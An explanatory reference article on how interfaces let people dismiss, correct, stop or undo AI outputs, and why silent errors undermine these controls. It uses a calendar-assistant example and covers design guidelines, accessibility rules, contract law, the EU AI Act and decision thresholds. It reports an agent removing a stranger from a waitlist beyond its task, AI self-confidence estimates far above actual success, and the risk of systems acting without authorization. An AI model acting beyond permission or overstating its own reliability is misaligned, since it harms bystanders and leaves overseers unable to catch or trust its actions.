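# Dismissing, correcting and undoing AI output: interface designs and whether they work when errors go unnoticed

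## What it means to recover from an AI's output

AI systems draft emails, rank search results, change files and book appointments, and some of what they produce is wrong. Software makers therefore give people ways to deal with errors, such as a button that closes a suggestion, a box for editing a draft, a prompt that waits for approval, a stop button or an undo command. An AI output is anything an AI system produces for a person or does on their behalf. A recovery mechanism is any interface feature for rejecting, changing, blocking, stopping or reversing such an output. Much of the vocabulary comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, where researchers were already debating undo in the 1980s and 1990s. Recovery has become more pressing with agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as editing files or sending messages, because an agent can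 carry out a step that a text suggestion leaves to the person.

### A cancelled meeting

Suppose Maya has scheduled a project review with four colleagues for Thursday at three and booked a meeting room. On Tuesday one of the colleagues, Tom, writes, "Thursday won't work for me after all." Maya's AI assistant, which can access her mail and calendar, treats the message as a reason to cancel the review. Tom only meant that the others should go ahead without him.

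The process begins with an inference. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that scanned an open email for signs of a meeting, estimated the probability that the user wanted the calendar, and then waited, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. Maya's assistant works similarly but can also complete the task. Until it does, nothing outside the software has changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, distinguishes the information an agent has accumulated, which the system can always discard, from the changes its actions have made to the world, which it may be unable to undo.

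In the next stage, display, a card above Tom's message shows Maya a draft cancellation notice. She can dismiss it, which means rejecting or ignoring it so that it has no effect. Or she can correct it, which means changing the wrong output into a right one. To do that, she can rewrite the notice as a reply to Tom alone, or type "keep the meeting, just tell Tom that's fine" and get a new draft.

If the design includes a confirmation, the assistant then waits for Maya's approval before it acts. Outlook has a similar step for people who cancel meetings by hand. According to Microsoft's *Cancel a meeting*, the organizer opens a cancellation form, can add a message, and has to click a button to send it. Approval can also come much earlier. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* covers standing instructions, such as declining every meeting that conflicts with an existing one.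 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, asks the user to approve the instruction once and then declines such invitations automatically. The user has approved only the rule, and may not see which invitations it declined until afterwards, in a list of recent actions.

Then the notices go out. This is the point of effect, when an output starts to have consequences outside the interface. If the work takes a while, Maya may still be able to stop it partway. For example, if the assistant were cancelling twelve weekly reviews one at a time, she could stop it after the fourth and keep the other eight.

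The consequences now spread even if the assistant does nothing more. Colleagues fill the free hour, another team takes the room, and someone gives up a train ticket. If Maya discovers the error at this stage, she can try undo, a command that reverses an action already taken. Google's calendar keeps a deleted event in a trash folder for 30 days, and the user can restore it from there. The guests then have to reply to the invitation again, according to Google's *Delete an event*, and if the room is no longer free, it appears crossed out in the event. In Outlook, cancelling a meeting also deletes its agenda, notes and attachments. Maya can only offer compensation to the colleague who gave up the train ticket. Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund or an apology.

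Real products do not always show the user an action before taking it. *Copilot can reschedule conflicting events in Outlook* (Foran, 2026) announced a feature that moves personal appointments and one-to-one meetings when something more important comes up. The user turns it on for an event and can set acceptable times. Copilot then moves the event when needed, and Microsoft directs users to a notifications pane to see what has been moved. The other person in the meeting receives an ordinary update, with no sign that Copilot rather than the user changed the time.

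### Terms that are easy to confuse

A person can dismiss a suggestion by rejecting it or by ignoring it, and when the suggestion is harmless, it hardly matters which. LookOut accepted either. A user could say "go away" or close the message, and if the user didn't answer, the animated character on the screen withdrew after a while. The choice matters when a system treats silence as approval. If the assistant cancels the review unless Maya objects within ten seconds, ignoring the assistant lets the cancellation go ahead.

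Dismissal also requires something on the screen to dismiss. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. It compared two versions with the same 50% accuracy, one tuned to avoid missing requests and the other to avoid false highlights. People who used the version with more false highlights judged it about 13 percentage points more accurate and were more willing to accept it. The researchers hypothesize that false highlights are easier to recover from, because a reader can ignore a wrong highlight but has to read more carefully and schedule the meeting by hand when the assistant misses a request.

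Correction also covers two activities, editing the output and asking for a new one. Editing changes particular words and leaves the rest alone. A new output may differ in places that were fine before, so there is more to check. Changing a setting does not count as correction, because it affects only how the system behaves from then on and leaves the notice in front of Maya as it was. Several evaluators did count it as correction when Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) tried out a draft of the advice to designers in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*.

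Stopping a process doesn't undo what it has already done, although the stop and undo buttons may sit side by side. Jambon (1997), in *Error Recovery Representations in Interactive System Development*, distinguishes three commands. Cancel abandons a command the user is still specifying, stop ends a running process, and undo reverses an effect. In his example, a user can stop a long print job, but the pages already in the tray stay printed. The same applies to Maya's four cancelled reviews.

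The word "undo" can also refer to either a command or its result. Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, complained that earlier work had concentrated on the functionality of undo and neglected the support that users need. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, went further and treated undo as the user's intention to recover from an error rather than as a system function. An undo command can work as specified and still not achieve the recovery the user intended.

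Restoration, the strict form of recovery, returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which classifies agents' actions by how far anyone can reverse them, gives three requirements for restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The person recovering it must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's intervention. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A calendar with a trash folder may well supply the record, and Maya has the authority to restore her own event, but her colleagues have already read the notice. Jambon calls the alternative to restoration forward recovery and compares it to gluing a broken plate. Compensation is a type of forward recovery, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces,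 gives the example of sending a cancellation message after an erroneous notification.

### Why AI errors are a different problem

Designers of ordinary undo mostly had human slips in mind. Dix and colleagues describe a writer who selects a whole document to change its font and accidentally presses the delete key. The writer sees the damage at once and has a fair idea of what caused it, and the delete key does the same thing every time.

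With AI, the errors come from the system, and designers have to expect them. Amershi and colleagues observe that errors are so common in such systems that the old design principle of preventing them is hard to follow reliably. Users therefore have to recover from errors as part of normal use.

The errors also vary from case to case. Amershi and colleagues point out that a system may respond differently to the same text after an update, or behave differently for different users. This makes it harder for people to learn where to look for errors. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) even recommends consistency over accuracy, because users can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. If the assistant always confused "next Friday" with "this Friday", Maya would soon learn to check Fridays. She has no similar pattern to watch for if it misreads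 one polite refusal in thirty for no reason she can make out.

Finally, a wrong output often looks like a right one. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly documented incidents and found 152 in which nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people. Most of these involved systems with little autonomy, where the error was typically in a finished output that nothing marked as wrong. One was a A$440,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. It contained fabricated academic references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. Maya's cancellation notice could look just as correct, with the right meeting, the right date and a courteous apology. It would be a silent error, meaning one that nothing in the interface signals, so the person has to find it unprompted.

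### The argument from reversibility

The argument for relying on recovery is that a mistake does little harm if a person can reverse the output. Dix and colleagues argued that the real reason for undo is to reduce risk. People use computers to get large effects from small actions, so small mistakes can also have large effects, and undo lets the user back out. Salon (2000) reported the interface designer Jef Raskin's view that people get so used to "Are you sure?" prompts that they click OK even when they should click Cancel. This is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it often. The article recommended a general undo facility instead of such prompts.

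The argument is appealing for AI because undo demands less of the user than confirmation does. Suppose the assistant handles 100 messages and gets 95 right. A confirmation step interrupts Maya 100 times, while undo requires her to act only five times. On its help page for automatic rescheduling, Microsoft offers similar reassurance under the heading "You're in control", saying that users can check what Copilot has moved and change the time of an event whenever they want.

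Whether the mistake really does little harm depends on four premises:

1. The person notices the error.
2. The person notices it in time.
3. The person finds the control and uses it.
4. The control restores what matters.

Recovery cannot begin until the user notices the error. The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction* defines recoverability as the ability to reach a goal "after recognition of some error". Jambon places detection and explanation before recovery, though he allows that a user can sometimes press undo without understanding what went wrong. To notice the error, Maya has to open the notice or the notifications pane and compare it with what Tom wrote. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it, would make her less likely to do this.

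The undo window is the time during which an action can still be reversed. Jambon illustrates it with a pilot who forgets to lower the landing gear. If the pilot notices early, lowering the gear solves the problem. If the pilot notices somewhat later, the only option is to break off the landing and go round again, which takes extra time and fuel. Once the aircraft is on the runway, it is too late for either. In a calendar, the useful window can be shorter than the official one. Google's trash keeps a deleted event for 30 days, but restoring Thursday's review on Friday doesn't help because the time for the review has passed.

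A person who notices an error in time still needs a control that she can find and that covers that error. Google Calendar lets people see and restore deleted events only on a computer, so a user who spots the error on a phone has to switch to one. If someone deletes a recurring meeting with the option "This and following events", those events don't go to the trash, so they can't be restored from there.

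The control has to restore whatever the person cares about. Restoring the calendar entry may be enough for a routine check-in, but someone who spent weeks arranging a review might need the replies, the room and the attached papers back.

All the premises must hold, because the harm remains if any one fails. If each held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, all of them would hold only about 66% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why a good undo command is not enough on its own. Wang and colleagues arrived at a similar division by sorting incidents according to what had failed. Besides the 152 undetected errors, they counted 60 incidents in which people had no real opportunity to intervene in time, 42 in which an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human failed, and 42 with no effective repair. An incident could fall into several categories, and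 the counts cover only incidents that reached public databases, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

The person harmed by an AI's action may not be the one who holds the controls, though all four premises refer to "the person" as if they were the same. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waitlist. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the place. The member who lost the place had no connection with the agent or its user.

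## What design guidelines, accessibility standards and laws require

Design guidelines recommend some recovery mechanisms for AI products, an accessibility standard calls for others, and a few laws make them compulsory. The first premise of the argument from reversibility is that the person notices the error, so the key difference between these texts for silent errors is how they treat that premise. A rule can take it for granted that the person will notice, make someone responsible for noticing, or require the system to check for errors itself.

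### Microsoft's rules on dismissal and correction

Four of the 18 guidelines that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019 directly concern recovery. Designers should "make it easy to dismiss or ignore undesired AI system services" (Guideline 8, "Support efficient dismissal") and "make it easy to edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong" (Guideline 9, on efficient correction). When the system is uncertain about the user's goals, it should either "engage in disambiguation", for instance by offering several options, or "gracefully degrade" its services, which means doing less (Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt"). Users should be able to "globally customize what the AI system monitors and how it behaves" (Guideline 17, "Provide global controls").

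Practitioners who tested the guidelines on popular products supplied examples of each:

| Guideline | A product that followed it | A product that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| 8, dismissal | A voice assistant stopped listening when the user said "nevermind" or stayed silent | A navigation app suggested places from the user's calendar and gave no way to remove them |
| 9, correction | A navigation app with the wrong parking spot let the user drag it to the right place on the map | An activity tracker let the user delete a step count but not change it |
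| 10, doubt | A phone keyboard offered three or four words instead of completing the word by itself | An email product sorted messages without showing when it was unsure or asking for help |
| 17, global controls | A photo organizer let the user turn on location history so that it could group pictures by place | An email product let the user turn sorting on or off, but only for all messages at once |

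Guidelines 8 and 9 assume that the person already knows something is wrong. Someone has to judge that the output is "undesired" or that "the AI system is wrong" before either control is of use. Drivers who remember where they parked can move the app's marker straight away, but those who have forgotten, and so need the app most, discover the error when they reach an empty space. In an interview with Mols in *Teaming Up with Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Weld, who worked on the guidelines, gave the example of an email program that suggests replies. He ignores a suggestion that is completely wrong, and he selects and edits one that is slightly wrong. Both choices depend on reading the suggestion and judging how wrong it is, which is easy with a one-line reply and much harder with a long report.

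Under Guideline 10, by contrast, the system acts on its own uncertainty, before the user has noticed anything. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* gives the example of AutoReplace in Word, which shows several possible corrections when it is unsure of the right one. Maya's assistant would similarly ask whether to cancel the review or just tell Tom that his absence is fine. But it would ask only if it detected the ambiguity in Tom's message, so the guideline would not help if the assistant misread the message with high confidence.

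The controls in Guideline 17 can help users who haven't noticed a particular error. Maya could prevent the mistaken cancellation by barring the assistant from cancelling any meeting. But she would need some reason to expect trouble with cancellations, and she would also lose the correct ones.

### How the guidelines came about

The team started with 168 recommendations from industry guidelines, articles for the general public and research papers. Three members grouped these into 35 concepts. The team then dropped concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI. It wrote up the remaining 20 as guidelines.

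Eleven team members then each spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 guidelines in products of their choice. The team then merged some guidelines and removed others. They also decided that no guideline should contain a conjunction, so that a designer could tell clearly whether a product followed it. They split one early guideline, "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal", into three. The final set had 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper.

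One of the mergers affects silent errors. The list of 20 had one guideline on letting users know when to take over and another on handing the task to a human where that made sense. The evaluators found few examples of either in the products they examined, so the team treated both as instances of Guideline 10, which covers what a system should do when it is uncertain. The first guideline comes close to a rule about noticing errors, but designers using the final list have to infer it from Guideline 10.

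The team also included only rules that someone could check by inspecting an interface. It left out Horvitz's principle of choosing an action by its expected costs and benefits, because following that principle requires decisions about the underlying model.

### What the test with practitioners showed

Forty-nine people with experience in human-computer interaction then tested the guidelines on 20 products, two in each of ten categories. Each person took one AI feature of a familiar product, such as route planning in a navigation app, and looked for cases in which it followed or violated each guideline. After the researchers had removed duplicates and misunderstandings, they had 785 examples:

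- 313 in which the product followed the guideline
- 277 in which it violated the guideline
- 89 that fell in between
- 106 in which the participant judged that the guideline didn't apply

Setting aside the last group, participants saw a guideline followed in 46% of cases and violated in 41%.

Guidelines 2, 11 and 17 were among those with many more violations than applications. Guideline 2, on making clear how often the system may make mistakes, and Guideline 11, on making clear why it did what it did, are the most likely to give a user grounds for suspecting an error. The products of the time were therefore weak where users need help noticing silent errors. Guideline 10 was hard to assess. One participant remarked that assessing it would take a long period of use and perhaps some knowledge of how the system works.

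The test showed that the guidelines are relevant, in the sense that practitioners could find examples of them in ordinary products. It also showed which wordings were unclear. The researchers rewrote nine guidelines, and most of the 11 experts who compared the old and new versions preferred the new one for eight of the nine.

The test does not show that users recover from errors, because no participant had to find and correct one. A practitioner could credit a product with following Guideline 9 because it had an edit button, even if an ordinary user would never have had reason to press it. Microsoft warns against using the guidelines as a simple checklist and says that high-stakes uses, such as semi-autonomous vehicles, may need their own rules. It still offers designers the list by Amershi and colleagues, with a library of design patterns and a workbook for deciding which guidelines to apply.

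### What users say they prefer

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) investigated whether ordinary users would want products that follow the guidelines, without building any products. In a factorial survey, participants read short descriptions of a situation in which the researchers systematically vary one or two details. Li and colleagues ran a separate survey for each of the 18 guidelines. Participants read about two fictional office products, Kelso and Ione, which were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other violated it. They rated both products on trust, quality and feelings such as control, then chose the one they would rather use.

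In two of the surveys, too many participants failed to see the intended difference, and the researchers discarded them. The other 16 had 1,043 participants who passed the attention checks. The results for the four recovery guidelines were as follows:

| Guideline | What the product that followed it offered | Share preferring that product | Effect on feeling in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, dismissal | A button to dismiss slide design suggestions | 92% | 0.23 |
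| 9, correction | The ability to change a suggested layout after selecting it | 93% | 0.32 |
| 10, doubt | A list of words when autocomplete was unsure, instead of its best guess | 94% | 0.20 |
| 17, global controls | A setting to mark contacts as important, so that their emails always reached the main inbox | 89% | 0.10 |

The last column gives generalized eta-squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings explained by whether the guideline was followed. The researchers counted values from 0.02 as small, from 0.13 as medium and from 0.26 as large. Each survey used its own scenario, so the figures can't be used to rank the guidelines.

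People clearly like having these controls in products described to them, but the surveys didn't test whether people notice errors. All participants read that the product "sometimes made mistakes", so they knew about the errors before they considered the controls. Half of them read that it mostly worked well and the other half that it only sometimes did, but for most guidelines this made no significant difference to the results. Li and colleagues suspect that reading a sentence about poor performance affects people less than experiencing it.

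In the survey on Guideline 11, all but one of 65 participants preferred the product that explained its recommendations, although the description didn't include the contents of an explanation. This is a reason for caution about preferences, and Li and colleagues warn that people might trust a system merely because an explanation is available. A correction feature could have a similar effect. In the survey on Guideline 9, participants trusted the product with editable layouts more and considered it more reliable, with effects of 0.20 and 0.19. If being able to fix errors makes people trust a product more, it may also make them check its output less. The surveys can't settle this because participants had no output to check.

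Li and colleagues describe other companies' guidance as mostly advice on broader practice, such as working out whether an AI system meets a user need at all. They list documents from Google, IBM and SAP on AI systems in general, and from Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook on conversational AI. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* does address silent errors, which it calls background errors. In these cases, the system is not working correctly, but neither the user nor the system registers an error. Better editing controls can't help with these errors, so developers have to find them.

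### Reversible, checked or confirmed

Formal rules about reversing mistakes are older than today's AI products. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. Success criterion 3.3.4, set out in W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008), covers web pages on which a user makes a legal commitment or a financial transaction, changes or deletes stored data, or submits answers to a test. The page has to meet at least one of three conditions:

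- **Reversible:** the user can reverse the submission.
- **Checked:** the page checks "data entered by the user" for input errors and gives the user a chance to correct them.
- **Confirmed:** the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalizing the submission.

A page has to satisfy only one of the conditions, so a calendar page that let Maya restore a deleted event could meet the criterion without ever showing her what she was about to delete. Confirmation and reversal both depend on the person noticing the mistake, either on the review screen or later, when it can still be reversed.

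Checking is the only condition that requires the software to look for errors, and it covers only input errors, such as a missing field or an impossible date. The assistant's cancellation notice would pass, since the meeting exists and the date is valid. The phrase "entered by the user" also fits poorly when an agent fills in the form, because the drafters had human mistakes in mind. According to NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 3.3.4*, the intent is to help users with disabilities avoid serious consequences from a mistake in an action that cannot be reversed.

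A stricter criterion, 3.3.6, extends the same three options to every web page that requires the user to submit information. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)* notes that people with disabilities "may be more likely to make mistakes, or not notice them", but the criterion adds no fourth option for unnoticed mistakes. Reversibility is probably the best of the three for these mistakes, because it gives the person more time to notice them.

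### Mistakes made with electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, attaches legal consequences to similar design choices. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person's review, which covers both simple ordering systems and modern AI agents.

Section 10 lets a person avoid the effect of a mistake they made when dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly notify the other party on learning of the mistake, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have used or benefited from it.

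Suppose Maya orders 100 chairs from a supplier's automated system when she meant to order 10. If the system accepts the order immediately and offers no way to change it, she can get out of the purchase by acting promptly once she discovers the error. If the system first shows her the quantity and asks her to confirm, the supplier can argue that she had a chance to correct it, even if she clicked without reading. Under this rule, a confirmation step can therefore move the loss to the person who failed to notice the error. Her duty to notify the supplier begins only when she learns of the mistake, but if the chairs are already in use by then, she can no longer get out of the purchase under this rule.

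The section covers mistakes made by the individual, but when AI is involved, the system usually makes the mistake. If Maya had asked for 10 chairs and her own assistant had ordered 100, the error would not have been hers, and the agent at fault would not have belonged to the other party. The provision fits that case poorly, so she would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake and her contract with the supplier.

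Another part of section 10 does concern detection. It applies when two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. If the procedure would have revealed the error to the party that skipped it, the other party can avoid the effect of the erroneous record, leaving the loss with the party that did not check. This rule is much easier to apply between businesses with agreed procedures than to a person glancing through an assistant's drafts.

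### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI output itself and mentions automation bias by name. Its rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI safety components in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The oversight rules would not cover an ordinary calendar assistant like Maya's.

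The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to July 2026. The provider, typically the company that develops the system, must supply it to the deployer, the organization that uses it, in a way that enables the people assigned to oversight to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
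- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The power to override or reverse an AI system's output is useful only to someone who has a reason to use it. Article 14 also makes detection part of the overseer's task, but some errors give the overseer little to detect. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly ranks a strong applicant 180th out of 200, and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. Nothing has broken down, and a low rank looks the same whether or not the applicant deserved it, so the recruiter has no reason to open that file and override the ranking. The applicant would have every reason to object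 but can't change the ranking.

The provision on automation bias is also limited, because it requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, not to prevent it. A recruiter may know that people rely too much on rankings and still have only four minutes per application. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a requirement of awareness is difficult to enforce. Deployers largely control working conditions such as time pressure.

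Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification systems. When one identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This check is required even when no one suspects an error, although both people could still confirm a wrong match. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

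None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Some systems in use in 2028 may therefore never have had to meet Article 14.

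### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued that human oversight does not make a flawed system acceptable. The evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, in his view, putting a human formally in charge can give an agency a false sense of security when it adopts a faulty algorithm, and can let the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithm causes.

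*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a critic with a similar complaint. The critic says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies by requiring them, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification. For the recruitment system, this would mean testing whether recruiters can pick out wrongly ranked applicants before anyone relies on them to do so.

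Supporters of Article 14 can answer part of this criticism by pointing out that the article treats oversight as one of several safeguards. Oversight is meant to reduce risks "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements", and the Act has separate requirements on matters such as accuracy and risk management. The article also names automation bias, so its drafters can hardly have believed that overseers are infallible. And removing the power to override would make things worse for people who do notice an error.

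Green's argument allows for keeping the stop button, but he says it should not count as protection until someone has shown that people press it when they should. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and doesn't itself require a trial with planted errors to measure that share. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working override, and still not know how many wrong outputs overseers miss.

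## When a system should act, ask or only suggest

Microsoft's Guideline 10 recommends that a system ask or do less when it is in doubt, but gives no way to work out how much doubt is too much. Horvitz had proposed a calculation for this in 1999. Some researchers then wanted software agents that would act for people, while others wanted better tools for people to use themselves. Horvitz argued for mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the user or the software can take the next step, and tried them out in the LookOut scheduling system.

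### How LookOut chose what to do

LookOut's probabilities came from a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Its developers trained it on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. The classifier kept learning. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved that message as another positive example.

This probability determined whether LookOut waited, asked or went ahead. If it went ahead but couldn't find a day and time in the message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. In manual mode, it waited for the user to click its icon, though it could show a red check mark when it would otherwise have acted.

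### The threshold for acting

Either the user wants the action or not, and the system can either act or do nothing. That makes four outcomes, and Horvitz gives each a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

Acting: p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)

Doing nothing: p × U(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(nothing, unwanted)

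The system should act when the first is larger. To find the threshold, set the two equal and collect the terms:

p × [U(act, wanted) − U(nothing, wanted)] = (1 − p) × [U(nothing, unwanted) − U(act, unwanted)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of a wanted action, B. The bracket on the right is the cost of an unwanted one, C. So pB = (1 − p)C, and the threshold is:

p = C / (C + B)

If the harm of a wrong action equals the benefit of a right one, the system should act when p, the probability that the action is right, is above 0.5. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 0.75.

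The threshold depends on the situation. It rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window is then more annoying. It falls when the screen is large, because the window covers less of what the user is doing, and when the user is in a hurry, because they then lose more if the system fails to help.

### When asking is better

Asking usually has a lower utility than acting if the user wants the action, because it adds a step, and a higher one if the user doesn't. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

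| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these invented numbers, the system should do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. At p = 0.5, asking has an expected utility of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for each of the other two options. If questions became more disruptive and both values in the middle row fell by 0.25, asking would never be the best choice.

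Doctors face a similar decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between. The risks of the test correspond to the disruption caused by asking a user a question.

A question is useful for the decision only if the answer could change what the system does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduced the Ask2Decide benchmark, in which a program calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so whether a question was worth asking is not a matter of opinion. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents built on language models. Before each step, the agent estimates the likely answers to a question and how much each would improve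 its decision. It asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping. One alternative was to keep asking questions until the model's confidence reached a fixed threshold. The best threshold depended on the penalty for each question. In a game that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, it was 0.9 when the penalty was 0.01 points and 0.5 when it was 0.10. A designer who copies a confidence threshold from one product to another may therefore get too many questions or too few.

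People also seem to weigh ambiguity and stakes when deciding whether to ask, though not quite as the formula would suggest. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) gave about 120 people instructions such as fetching a pot from a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In versions with higher stakes, a mistake could mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ambiguity raised participants' ratings of how likely they were to ask by about 20 points out of 100, and higher stakes by only about 4.

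### When the error may go unnoticed

Horvitz's formula uses a single value for an unwanted action. This was reasonable for LookOut, because its mistakes appeared on the user's screen and the user still had to save the appointment. If Maya's assistant sends the cancellation notice by itself, the harm depends heavily on whether she finds out in time. The following extension, which is this reference's own illustration and not Horvitz's, separates the two cases.

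Let u be the cost of undoing an unwanted action, L the loss if it goes unnoticed, and d the chance that the person notices in time. The expected cost of a wrong action is then:

C = d·u + (1 − d)·L

As before, the system should act rather than do nothing when p exceeds C / (C + B).

Suppose a correct cancellation saves Maya one minute (B = 1), undoing a wrong one takes her half a minute (u = 0.5), and a wrong one she doesn't notice leads to 50 minutes of apologies and rescheduling (L = 50).

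| Chance of noticing in time (d) | Expected cost of a wrong action (C) | Threshold for acting | Wrong actions per 100 at which acting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 2.975 | 0.75 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 25.25 | 0.96 | 4 |

If Maya notices every error, the assistant can be wrong more often than right and still save her time, but if she misses one error in 20, it has to be right at least three times out of four. At that accuracy, the errors she misses account for 84% of the expected loss.

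### What an undo button can justify

A product team that justifies automation by saying that users can always undo it is relying on the first row of the table. An undo button makes u small, but it doesn't make d equal to 1. To judge whether the automation is worthwhile, the team needs to estimate d, for example through experiments with planted errors, which a later section covers.

Improving the undo button wouldn't help much either. With d at 0.95, an undo command that took Maya no time would lower the threshold only from 0.75 to 0.71, whereas raising d to 0.99 would lower it to 0.50. The team would do better to make wrong cancellations easier to spot.

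Undo is still worth having, because without it even the errors Maya notices could each take up 50 minutes of her time, and the threshold would be 0.98. Reversibility is also a good reason to let the assistant act on small matters. If it sometimes files a newsletter in the wrong folder, and a missed error wastes only a minute, the threshold is 0.43 even if she misses half of these errors.

Suggesting is safer than acting when a person isn't paying attention. If the system cancels Maya's review by mistake and she never opens the list of completed actions, the review stays cancelled. If it only drafts the cancellation, her colleagues receive nothing unless she sends it. Drafting is no safer, though, if she sends the draft without reading it.

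Asking can be better than acting even well above the thresholds in the table, which compare acting only with doing nothing. Suppose a question takes Maya 0.1 minutes and she always answers it correctly. At d = 0.95, asking is then better than acting until p reaches about 0.97. This depends on her reading the question, which becomes less likely as she gets used to being asked.

### Where the numbers come from

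The formula works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that when the system gives a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks. After one agent wrote a solution, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the solutions were correct. The gap was smaller but still large for GPT-5.2 Codex (73% against 35%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (61% against 27%).

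If Maya's assistant were as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was, it would act at d = 0.95, because its stated confidence of 0.77 would be above the threshold of 0.75. With a true probability of 0.22, she would lose about two minutes per action on average. These figures don't apply directly to her assistant, because programming is a different task from working out what a colleague meant, and newer models may do better. But they are a good reason to test a model's stated confidence before using it as p.

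Training can improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent when its confidence estimates matched the outcomes of its tasks. In one simulated environment, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. However, even a gap of 0.05 matters when the threshold is 0.96.

A single probability of need can also leave out the quality and risk of the help. The assistant may be right that Maya wants to answer Tom and still write a bad reply. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, point out that two situations with the same probability of need can call for different choices if the proposed help differs in quality or risk. They also treat permission as a hard limit. If a lack of permission were only one factor to weigh, a large enough expected benefit could outweigh it, and the system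 could do something the user hadn't authorized.

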